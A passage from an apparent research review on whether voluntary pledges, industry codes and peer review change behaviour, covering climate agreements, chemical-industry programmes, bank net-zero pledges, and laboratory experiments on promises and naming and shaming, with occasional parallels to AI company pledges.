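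Legal form alone therefore looks like a poor predictor of conduct. Nearly all the agreements in the review were binding, and in most fields they had no measurable effect. The evidence for sanctions is stronger. Hafner-Burton, in *Trading Human Rights*, found that trade agreements making market benefits conditional on respect for human rights reduced repression more than softer human rights agreements did. The effect of reviewing governments' conduct seems to depend more on the setting. The 2022 synthesis found signs that treaties negotiated in larger groups had smaller effects, and the North Sea ministers were a small group who met every few years to discuss a problem their voters cared about. A committee that comments on reports from 150 governments has fewer of these advantages.

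### National climate pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 combines binding and non-binding promises. Every member must submit a new climate pledge every five years, but it chooses its own target and has no treaty duty to achieve it. The agreement provides for review but not sanctions. Although submitting a pledge is a legal duty, more than nine in ten governments missed the February 2025 deadline for the latest round. Many submitted one later that year.

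The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept their pledges. The difference measures how far policies fall short of the pledges, not whether the pledges changed policy. The projection for existing policies was higher in 2015, at 3 to 3.5°C, but solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since then, and governments would have bought many of them without the pledges.

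Almost every country joined the agreement, so researchers have hardly any countries outside it for comparison. They can compare governments that pledged large cuts with governments that pledged small ones, but each government chose its own target, so the selection effect applies here too.

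## Statistical studies of companies that joined voluntary programmes

Companies offer better evidence than governments in one respect, because most corporate programmes, unlike the Paris Agreement, have many similar non-members that researchers can compare with the members. American manufacturers above a certain size have also had to report each plant's toxic emissions to the government since 1987. The companies compile the figures themselves, but members and non-members use the same form.

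### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. It first invited 555 companies with large releases, and by March 1994 it had invited more than 8,000, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. The EPA ran workshops and shared technical information with companies that joined, and it had no penalty for those that then did nothing.

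Releases fell ahead of schedule. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, examined the reductions in *Toxic Substances*. It found that 40 per cent came before the programme existed and 26 per cent came from companies that never joined. GAO concluded that most of the fall could not readily be credited to the programme. If those two shares do not overlap, participants made the remaining 34 per cent after the programme began, and they would have made some of those cuts anyway.

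Using 1988 as the starting point made the confusion worse, because a company that joined in 1991 could count all the reductions it had made in the previous three years. In an invented example, members and non-members each release 100 units in 1988, and the programme starts in 1991.

| | 1988 | 1991 | 1994 | Cut before the programme | Cut after it began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 76 | 52 | 24 | 24 |
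| Non-members | 100 | 91 | 82 | 9 | 9 |

An official who counts from 1988 finds that members cut 48 units and non-members 18, and credits the programme with 30. Counting from 1991 reduces the gap to 15. But members were already cutting 8 units a year before there was anything to join, non-members were cutting 3, and both groups simply carried on. Setting each group's later cut against its own earlier one gives

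$$(24 - 24) - (9 - 9) = 0$$

This adjustment can understate the programme's effect because it assumes that members would have kept up their earlier pace without the programme. Companies usually make the cheapest cuts first, so members may have slowed anyway. If they would have slowed to 5 units a year, they would have cut only 15 after 1991 without the programme, and the other 9 would be due to it.

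Disagreements of this sort explain much of the academic dispute over 33/50. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that participants had cut their releases significantly more than non-participants. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna replied in 2007 that the effect vanishes after allowing for changes over time, according to Innes and Sam's (2008) review of the exchange. Two of the 17 chemicals also damaged the ozone layer, and governments were phasing them out under other rules, so a company could meet part of its 33/50 goal by complying with those rules. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) write that some researchers call voluntary pollution programmes quite effective, while others, "with equal conviction", call them useless or worse.

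I would put more weight on the sceptics here, because the timing of the cuts is hard to explain away.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care, a programme the industry wrote itself, a condition of membership. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public and government distrust.

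Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox (2000) remark in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist inside. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

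King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and recorded how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They also asked business students which company names they recognised, to find out whether well-known firms were more likely to join. Well-known firms were more likely to join, as were large firms and firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business.

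Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The comparison with earlier trends is the most telling. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 10.8 percentage points over its level in the late 1980s, and members' rose by only about 1.7:

$$1.7 - 10.8 = -9.1 \text{ percentage points a year}$$

Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could truthfully announce large reductions while its members were falling behind.

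King and Lenox are cautious about calling the programme harmful. When they compared each company only with itself, the negative effect on relative performance was no longer statistically significant, though that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were and leave them fewer easy improvements. The models explain very little of the variation between companies, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and then stay flat for years.

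Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to deal with the selection effect more directly, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. To predict whether a company would join Responsible Care, they used the circumstances of its other plants, which had no direct influence on pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local politicians in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, but the politicians have no power over a Dow plant in Louisiana. By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year.

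That figure is less certain than it looks. An earlier version by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a somewhat smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. Its main estimate could not be distinguished from zero, with a range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The method also fails if a company applies what it learns about reducing pollution in one state to its operations in another. Both versions indicate that the programme did not cut pollution by any worthwhile amount.

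The same two researchers reached a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, which on the same base would be about 15 per cent. The larger figure assumes that pressure over pollution affects accidents only by leading companies to join. This is doubtful, since a plant under such pressure may store fewer dangerous chemicals whether or not its company joins. Even the smaller estimate amounts to about $180 million a year in avoided losses.

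Responsible Care therefore seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, even though the same companies were involved and neither goal was backed by penalties. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, which gives managers a strong incentive to use what they learn about preventing one, whereas routine emissions mostly harm people outside the company. Managers may also have taken the safety codes more seriously because the programme began as a response to an accident.

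### Adding outside auditors

The industry responded to criticism of Responsible Care by changing the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to Lenox that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. The representative also pointed out that the Johannesburg summit had recognised Responsible Care. Negotiators at that summit had deleted the Earth Charter's name.

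From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor. This comes close to a natural experiment, because one feature of an existing programme changed on a known date. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, it found no discernible effect on emissions. Members had several years' notice, so some may have improved before 2005, which would hide part of any effect. A simpler explanation is that an auditor can certify a company for having a procedure to reduce waste even if its waste is not falling.

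ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management published in 1996, also sets no limit on emissions, but it has a better record. To be certified, a plant must set its own environmental goals, train staff, keep records and pass regular outside audits. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American plants that the Clean Air Act classed as major sources of pollution. Certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for their earlier emissions, their past compliance with the law and the fact that plants chose whether to seek certification.

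That last adjustment depends on a statistical model of why plants join, and the model may not fully account for managers who sought the certificate because they had already decided to clean up. Results elsewhere are less encouraging. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Quebec's pulp and paper industry, where ISO 14001 did not bring the expected gains.

If the American result is right, pressure from customers may partly explain why certification worked for ISO 14001 but failed in Responsible Care. Ford and General Motors told their suppliers around 2000 to obtain ISO 14001 certificates, so a supplier that lost one could lose orders. Chemical companies that did poorly in a Responsible Care audit had no customers making a similar demand. Plants also sought ISO certificates individually, whereas the chemical association made certification compulsory for every member.

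### The UN Global Compact

The Global Compact, which the United Nations launched in 2000, asks companies to support broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. A company joins by having its chief executive send a letter. It must then publish a yearly account of its progress. The UN removes companies that fail to publish one, but it does not check whether the accounts are accurate or whether the companies have made any progress.

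Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared members with non-members among nearly 3,000 American companies between 2000 and 2010. They used commercial ratings of corporate conduct that count good and bad practices separately. This let them distinguish cheap improvements, such as writing a human rights policy, from costly ones, such as keeping a factory from polluting a river or dropping a profitable supplier that mistreats its workers. Members did better than non-members on the superficial measures and worse on the costly ones.

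One would expect this result if companies value their association with the UN and know that nobody is checking their conduct. But the ratings are a weak point because they rely partly on news reports and lawsuits, and misbehaviour makes a better story when the company has publicly endorsed UN principles. Some of the apparent decline could therefore reflect closer scrutiny. The better scores on inexpensive measures could overstate improvement, because raters may reward a policy document that has no effect inside the company.

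### Investors and chief executives

Signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment, which began in 2006 with UN backing, promise to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest, and must report each year on how they do so. In *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, Rajna Gibson Brandon and colleagues (2022) compared signatories' shareholdings with those of other institutions. Signatories outside the United States held shares in companies with better ESG ratings than other institutions did, but American signatories did not.

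Soohun Kim and Aaron Yoon's *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG* studied American mutual funds whose managers signed the UN Principles for Responsible Investment. The funds attracted money after the signing, but the ESG ratings of their holdings did not improve. Customers apparently took the signature as a sign of commitment, although signing required too little of managers to be a reliable one. A manager could object that portfolio ratings are a poor test because responsible investors sometimes buy shares in badly rated companies to reform them. Rating agencies also often disagree about the same company.

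In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a Business Roundtable statement committing them to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. The Roundtable, an American business lobby, had put shareholders first for decades. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), contacted the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said that their board of directors had not approved it. Boards normally approve major changes of policy, so the executives probably did not think they were making one. They may have believed that their companies already behaved this way, in which case the statement was sincere but had no effect.

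Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared signatories with other companies in the same industries and found that the signatories had broken environmental and labour rules more often. Much of that record predates the statement, so it is evidence about what kinds of companies signed. Responsible Care similarly attracted the dirtier chemical companies. A company with a poor record has more to gain from looking respectable. It is also likely to be large, and large companies receive more inspections.

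### Bank pledges to reach net zero

Banks that joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA), a UN-convened group founded in 2021, promised to align their lending with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Within 18 months of joining, each bank had to choose high-emission sectors and set targets for 2030. An outside body had to validate the targets within four years. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, call the alliance one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, if not the strictest, although the only clear ground for removal was failing to report.

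The study used the European Central Bank's register of loans to companies in the euro area and covered 331 banking groups, 34 of which had joined the alliance. Members were much larger than the other banks, with average assets of €446 billion against about €30 billion. Before the alliance existed, they also lent a larger share of their money to mining, which here includes oil and gas.

Sastry and colleagues started with the figure a bank would put in its own progress report, then added one comparison at a time.

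| Comparison | Change in lending to targeted sectors |
|---|---|
| Members after joining, against the same members before | 20 per cent lower |
| The same, relative to members' lending in other sectors | 13 per cent lower |
| The same, relative also to banks that did not join | No detectable reduction |

The last estimate is precise enough to rule out a reduction of more than 2.6 per cent. Banks outside the alliance had shifted their lending in much the same way, perhaps because companies in those sectors wanted fewer loans. Members were slightly more likely than other banks to take on new customers in the sectors they had targeted.

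Sastry and colleagues also checked the borrowers, because banks often say they would rather help polluters change than abandon them. Companies whose main lender had joined were no more likely to set a climate target of their own. Among 844 firms whose emissions are verified under the European carbon market, those borrowing from members did not cut emissions significantly more than the others. Member banks did not speed up their financing of renewable power either. The banks did benefit from joining, as their ESG ratings rose by about 0.6 points out of 10.

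The data end in 2023, about two years after most members joined and seven years before their first targets were due, so the study could have missed later changes. Other researchers have found that banks with climate pledges cut lending to coal companies or other large polluters. Most of that work uses syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to a large borrower. These make up only about 15 per cent of European banks' corporate lending, but they are the loans that campaigners and journalists can see. Both findings could be right if banks kept their promises on the loans outsiders could see, as the reputation mechanism predicts.

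### How the banking alliance ended

American politicians began to attack banks' membership of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA). In June 2024 Republicans in the House of Representatives condemned what they called "decarbonization collusion", according to Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo, banks risk zombie net zero targets*. Donald Trump won the election that November, and the six largest American banks left the alliance between early December and early January. The attorney general of Texas cited the departures while threatening banks over their remaining climate commitments.

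The alliance tried to keep its other members by relaxing its rules. In April 2025 they voted to loosen the requirement to align with the Paris Agreement, among other rules, according to Sustainable Investor's *Banking on Climate Action*. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The remaining banks voted to replace the membership organisation with a set of guidelines, and the alliance closed in October.

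All the departing banks except Wells Fargo appeared to keep their own net-zero pledges. But each could now decide what its pledge meant, and outsiders had no common timetable for comparing them. The banks left close together, which would be expected if each was waiting for a rival to go first, but the approaching change of president would have produced the same pattern.

The politicians accused the banks of depriving oil and gas companies of credit, an effect that Sastry and colleagues did not find in Europe. If joining had changed little about lending, leaving probably changed little too. The episode is still worrying for anyone who relies on reputation to enforce a pledge, because powerful outsiders threatened to punish companies for keeping their word, and the pledge gave the banks no legal duty to cite in their defence.

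### Which features go with real change?

The programmes differ in how outsiders checked members and what happened to those that did badly. The table adds the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care.

| Programme | Check on members | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
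| 33/50 | Public emissions data | None | Disputed; many cuts came before it began |
| Responsible Care to 2001 | Self-assessment | Expulsion, apparently unused in the 1990s | Fewer accidents; no cut in pollution |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors | Loss of certificate | No detectable further cut in emissions |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Loss of certificate, sometimes of customers | Lower emissions in the main American study |
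| Global Compact | None on conduct | Removal for not reporting | Better on cheap measures, worse on costly ones |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Outside validation of targets | Removal for not reporting | No detectable change in lending |
| INPO | Industry inspectors, with a regulator behind them | The regulator could close a plant | Safer plants, by one scholar's account |

Monitoring alone does not explain why some programmes succeeded and others failed. Auditors made no visible difference to chemical emissions, and the banks had some of the most elaborate reporting rules of any programme. What auditors measure probably matters more than whether a programme has them. Several of these programmes checked that companies had a plan, a target or a report, and the companies produced them.

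Expulsion has rarely been tried. An association that lives on membership fees is reluctant to expel a large member, and American competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another. INPO turned to the government instead. King and Lenox describe how it twice revealed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose research they draw on, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO also had few members, and regulation protected them from much of the usual competition. There was no group of similar nuclear plants outside INPO to compare with its members, so the evidence for its success comes from case studies.

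A credible threat of regulation may work even on companies that don't join a voluntary programme. In the Strategic Goals Program, another American scheme, joining had no robust effect on emissions, but the threat of regulation was associated with lower emissions among both participants and non-participants. Threats can also lead companies to join in order to put off enforcement. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that a company certified under Mexico's Clean Industry programme could in effect delay inspections and possible fines. If regulators become less strict with a company because it has signed a pledge, the pledge can make its conduct worse, which is one possible explanation for the higher pollution at Responsible Care plants.

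The accident study suggests that low cost also helps, but it makes success harder to interpret, because a company that saves money by preventing explosions might have learned to do so without a programme. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's list of what effective programmes share: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum for revising the rules. The failure of certification in Responsible Care casts some doubt on the value of impartial checks. The seven programmes differ in a dozen ways, so nobody can say with much confidence which feature produced the results.

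### Know-how that reached non-members

Defenders of voluntary programmes have a good reply to most of these studies. If members teach their methods to everyone else, non-members improve too, and comparing the groups conceals the benefit. What researchers measure is

$$\text{measured effect} = \text{effect on members} - \text{effect on non-members}$$

Suppose a programme cuts members' pollution by 20 per cent and, through shared methods, cuts non-members' by 18 per cent. A study comparing the two groups would find an effect of only 2 percentage points, and the programme would look like a failure even though it cut pollution across the industry by at least 18 per cent.

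Responsible Care could plausibly have influenced companies outside the programme, because its codes told members to examine the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers and to train them where necessary. King and Lenox found that the industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, and they suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to companies that had not joined. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and newspapers had just begun to use new emissions data to publish lists of the worst polluters, so either change could explain the faster improvement.

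The argument also fits the chemical results poorly. Members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, so shared know-how can explain the gap only if outsiders gained more from it than the companies that held the workshops. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger think it more likely that members gained more. Public pressure on non-members is a more plausible explanation, since only members could cite the programme in their defence.

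If member banks had led the whole industry away from fossil fuels, total lending to mining should have fallen. As a rough check, Sastry and colleagues' figures show that European banks' worldwide lending to mining stayed roughly stable before and after the alliance began.

Effects on non-members can also make a programme look more effective than it is. When American officials pressed the largest banks to stop lending to businesses with a high risk of fraud, the banks complied and the businesses borrowed the same amount from other banks. A comparison of the two groups of banks would have counted these loans twice, as a fall at the banks under pressure and a rise at the others, and shown a large effect even though total lending to these businesses had not changed.

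## Experiments on pledges, codes and public criticism

Studies of voluntary programmes cannot fully rule out the selection effect, because companies decide whether to join. Experimenters can avoid it by deciding who reads a code, makes a promise or faces criticism, but most of their subjects are students playing for small sums or people saying what they would do in an imaginary situation.

### A code of ethics for software developers

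The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code's effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then said what they would do in 11 awkward situations, most of them adapted from questions that programmers had posted online.

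The code made no significant difference for students or professionals in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software recognised an emissions test and cut the car's pollution only during the test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not.

The groups were rather small, so the gap of 5 percentage points on the Volkswagen question has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Even if the code had stopped one developer in ten from writing the software, the experiment could easily have failed to detect it. Still, eleven null results make a large, general effect unlikely. The comparison group also heard about ethical standards, so the experiment shows only what the code added to a general reminder. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in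 other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no effect.

Students' answers differed much more clearly by whether they knew about the scandal than by whether they had seen the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen afterwards would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that showing developers the parallels with notorious cases may influence them. This is worth testing, but students who follow the news may also differ from the others in other ways.

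Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues interviewed seven AI practitioners and surveyed 51 for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025). They concluded that companies do not sufficiently apply ethical guidelines in everyday work. A survey like this cannot show what the practitioners would have done without guidelines.

Developers have also begun to write ethical principles into their standing instructions for AI coding agents, which are programs that write and change software. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) found ethics-related statements in 39.4 per cent of 40,079 instruction files, mostly about accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. It did not test whether agents follow these statements. Agents would be easier to test than human developers, because a researcher can give an agent the same task hundreds of times, with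 and without the statement, and inspect the software it writes.

### Pledges and peer review in a climate game

To study the Paris Agreement's system of pledges and reviews, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, turned it into a game for 195 German students in groups of five. Each player had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer out of its 100, everyone lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily with the number of chips contributed, Q:

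$$P(\text{loss}) = \frac{100 - Q}{50}$$

Once a group had passed 50, each additional red chip lowered the risk by 2 percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player on top of the €0.05. The giver spent €1 and got back €0.45, while the five players together gained €2.25. Each player had a separate fund of €19, so nobody could lose their own money. Each would finish with €24 if everyone contributed everything, and with €14.50 if nobody contributed anything.

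Before contributing, the players set a target for the group and pledged individual amounts. Everyone could see the target and the pledges, but neither was binding. The players then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions of the game, they also graded one another from 1 to 6, as German schools do. Depending on the version, they gave the grades after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

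In every version, the average target was higher than the pledges, and the pledges were higher than the contributions. Grading raised targets and pledges but had less effect on contributions. Contributions increased most when players graded one another at the end, to 19 per cent above the level without grading, which cut the chance of losing the €20 from 84 to 62 per cent. Even this increase could be due to chance, since a difference that large would turn up about one time in nine if grading had no effect. Each version had only nine or ten groups, so the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

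Players' grades depended on when the review took place. When players gave grades before anyone had contributed, those who had pledged more got better ones. When the review came at the end, players who had contributed more got better grades, but among those who had contributed the same amount, the ones who had pledged more got worse grades. An early review therefore encourages big promises, which may be a problem for anyone who grades AI companies on the policies they publish.

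A few low contributors could ruin the result for their whole group. Of the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips, only one included a player who gave five or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 such players, and other members cut back after seeing how little those players gave. Low pledges predicted contributions better than high ones. With one exception, players who pledged little gave little, whereas players who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes very little.

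Later experiments gave mixed results on whether the procedure helps. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, found that it failed to improve cooperation, though they think it can act as a safeguard. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018) describes a different game, in which the parties must also accept the whole set of pledges. Players of a simplified version did better with the procedure than without it, perhaps because it let them learn how cooperative the others were before risking anything. An AI pledge would resemble this version if it took effect only once every leading developer had made a promise that the others accepted.

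### Why people keep promises that cost them money

Promises seem to work better between two people. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) describes a game in which player A can either stop at once, with $5 for each player, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gives A $12 unless it comes up 1. If A gets nothing, A cannot tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a 1. They play only once, so B has hardly any reputation to protect.

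Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which ending the game paid each player $7. Across the two versions, 32 of 93 Bs chose to roll when they could not communicate with A, compared with 52 of 91 when B could first write A a message. Messages from A to B made no such difference.

Of the Bs who wrote a promise, 79 per cent rolled the die, compared with 33 per cent of those who could have promised but didn't. This comparison could suffer from the selection effect, because Bs chose whether to promise. The experimenters, however, decided who could write at all. If being able to write affected only the 53 per cent of Bs who then made a promise, the effect of promising was

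$$\frac{57 - 34}{0.53} \approx 43 \text{ percentage points}$$

which is nearly the whole raw gap of 46 points. The estimate is rough, as the two versions give quite different results when taken separately, but it suggests that a promise without any penalty can change behaviour a good deal.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt. In their model, B feels worse about taking the money if B thinks that A was counting on a roll. Taking the money earns B an extra $4, so B rolls if

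$$10\,\gamma\,\tau > 4$$

where τ is how likely B thinks A considers a roll, and γ is B's sensitivity to guilt. If γ is 0.5, B rolls only when τ is above 0.8. A promise works by raising A's expectations, and B knows that it has raised them.

People may also dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations in an experiment with 192 German students. Pairs exchanged messages, and most players promised to roll if the computer picked them to decide. Half of those it picked then got a new partner. They knew this and could read the new partner's earlier conversation, so they could see whether someone else had made that person a promise. The partners did not know whether a switch had happened, so their expectations could not depend on it.

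Players who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time when they faced the person they had promised. They rolled only 54 per cent of the time when they faced someone who had received a promise from another player, although they thought that both kinds of partner expected about the same. Players who kept their partner and had made no promise rolled 52 per cent of the time. People seemed to feel bound by their own promises but not by other people's. A new chief executive may likewise feel less bound by pledges that a predecessor signed, although the parallel is imperfect because the new chief executive also inherits the company's reputation.

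In *Promises and Partner-Switch* (2020), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa argue that Vanberg's experiment concerns informal agreements rather than one-sided promises. AI pledges have features of both, since companies make promises to governments and the public, but often alongside their rivals.

Fear of what the experimenters would think does not seem to explain the results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the first experiment with a double-blind procedure to remove outside influence and concern for reputation, and obtained statistically indistinguishable data. Some people evidently keep promises even when their reputation is not at stake.

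However, the form of the promise made a big difference. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), player B could send only a bare, prewritten promise or nothing, rather than a message in their own words. Players then behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. Endorsing the Earth Charter is more like sending this prewritten promise than writing one's own. AI companies often help write what they sign, which may make the promise feel more like theirs.

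### Moving the signature to the top

In 2012 a widely cited paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top rather than at the bottom. The evidence came from two laboratory experiments with 161 people in total and a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers. Governments liked the idea because it seemed to cost almost nothing, though one local government spent six months and $15,000 worth of staff time trying to make the change.

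Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, including five of the original researchers, reported six studies with 5,794 people in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020). They found no benefit from signing first. One study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 participants, and 56 per cent of its comparison group cheated, which left plenty of room for signing first to reduce cheating. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles in their average odometer readings before the field study began. Random assignment would almost never produce such a gap among so many people. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, as Mazar, one of its authors, records in *Living #100* (2023).

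The failed replication concerns only where people sign. Several other laboratory studies have found that people cheat less after making an honesty pledge than without one. The failed replication is also a reason to distrust striking results from small samples, including those on promises, where Charness and Dufwenberg had fewer than 50 pairs in each version of their experiment. Their main finding is better supported than the 2012 result, though, because others have reproduced it.

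### The public as enforcer

Public criticism might hold a signatory to a pledge that no court will enforce. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) asked American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25 per cent. In the first experiment, each of the 2,884 participants read one of three randomly assigned outcomes: the government then passed no new laws, passed laws that cut emissions by 5 per cent, or passed laws that cut them by 25 per cent. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

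| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 per cent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism from other countries, the US government gained 47 points of approval by doing a fifth of what it had promised and 56 points by doing all of it. When other countries criticised it only if it fell short, the difference between the two grew from 9 points to about 30. Criticism made little difference when the government did nothing, probably because most people already disapproved.

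Further experiments tested how a government might respond to criticism. If it apologised and promised to do more, criticism of the 5 per cent cut reduced approval by 8 points instead of 22. Such an apology is itself another promise that nobody can enforce, and Tingley and Tomz doubt that the public would accept it indefinitely. Telling other countries not to meddle helped much less. Whether the critics were allies made little difference. Criticism of the 5 per cent cut reduced approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

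Making a pledge may change what the public wants. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) describes earlier survey experiments in which Americans supported emissions controls much more strongly in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though the agreement's commitments were voluntary.

Companies may benefit from half-measures too. Tingley and Tomz cite experiments in which companies won goodwill from citizens, interest groups and politicians by taking partial steps on environmental problems. They also cite work suggesting that criticism from campaigners can reduce that goodwill. If people judge AI companies in the same way, critics will have the most effect on a company that has published a safety framework but left out part of what it promised.

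These experiments probably overstate the effect of criticism, because every participant in the criticised group read about it. Most voters would never hear of a foreign government's complaint, and fewer still would notice a missing section in a safety framework. Approval in a survey is also easier to change than votes or purchases. Practitioners are still fairly optimistic. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports that 57 per cent of more than 800 people surveyed who were involved in climate negotiations expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect.

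### From the laboratory to the boardroom

It is easy to give the right answer in a questionnaire, so a code that does not change developers' answers seems unlikely to change what they do at work. But a code might help most when a manager asks a developer to do something wrong, such as write software that cheats a test. The developer can cite the code as a reason to refuse, and colleagues who know it may back the refusal. The ACM experiment did not test this because its participants had no real manager.

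The sums in the promise experiments were tiny. Keeping a promise cost Vanberg's players €4, and each decision had only a one-in-eight chance of counting, so the expected cost was €0.50. An AI company might forgo hundreds of millions of dollars by delaying a model. However, the manager who decides may lose only part of a bonus, so a moderate dislike of breaking promises could still affect an expensive decision. Shareholders, who lose more and never made the promise, will probably press the manager to break it.

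In the laboratory, the person who makes a promise also decides whether to keep it. In a company, policy staff may draft a pledge, the chief executive sign it, the board set the budget and engineers judge whether the tests were good enough. Each can then break the pledge without feeling that they have broken a promise of their own. But staff who took the pledge seriously may object to breaking it, a pressure that is missing from games between two strangers.

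The players in the promise experiments also had no rivals who could make a promise more expensive to keep. Keeping it cost B $4, whatever other pairs did. The climate game comes closer to competition, because what one player gave affected how much the others were willing to give, but a generous player did not lose customers to a selfish one.

Review may work better outside the laboratory. The students in the climate game identified one another only by letter and played the real game once, so a bad grade at the end had no consequences. The North Sea ministers had to meet again a few years later, and an AI company that gets a poor review still has to deal with the same governments, customers and researchers the following year.

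## Audits of what AI companies did after pledging

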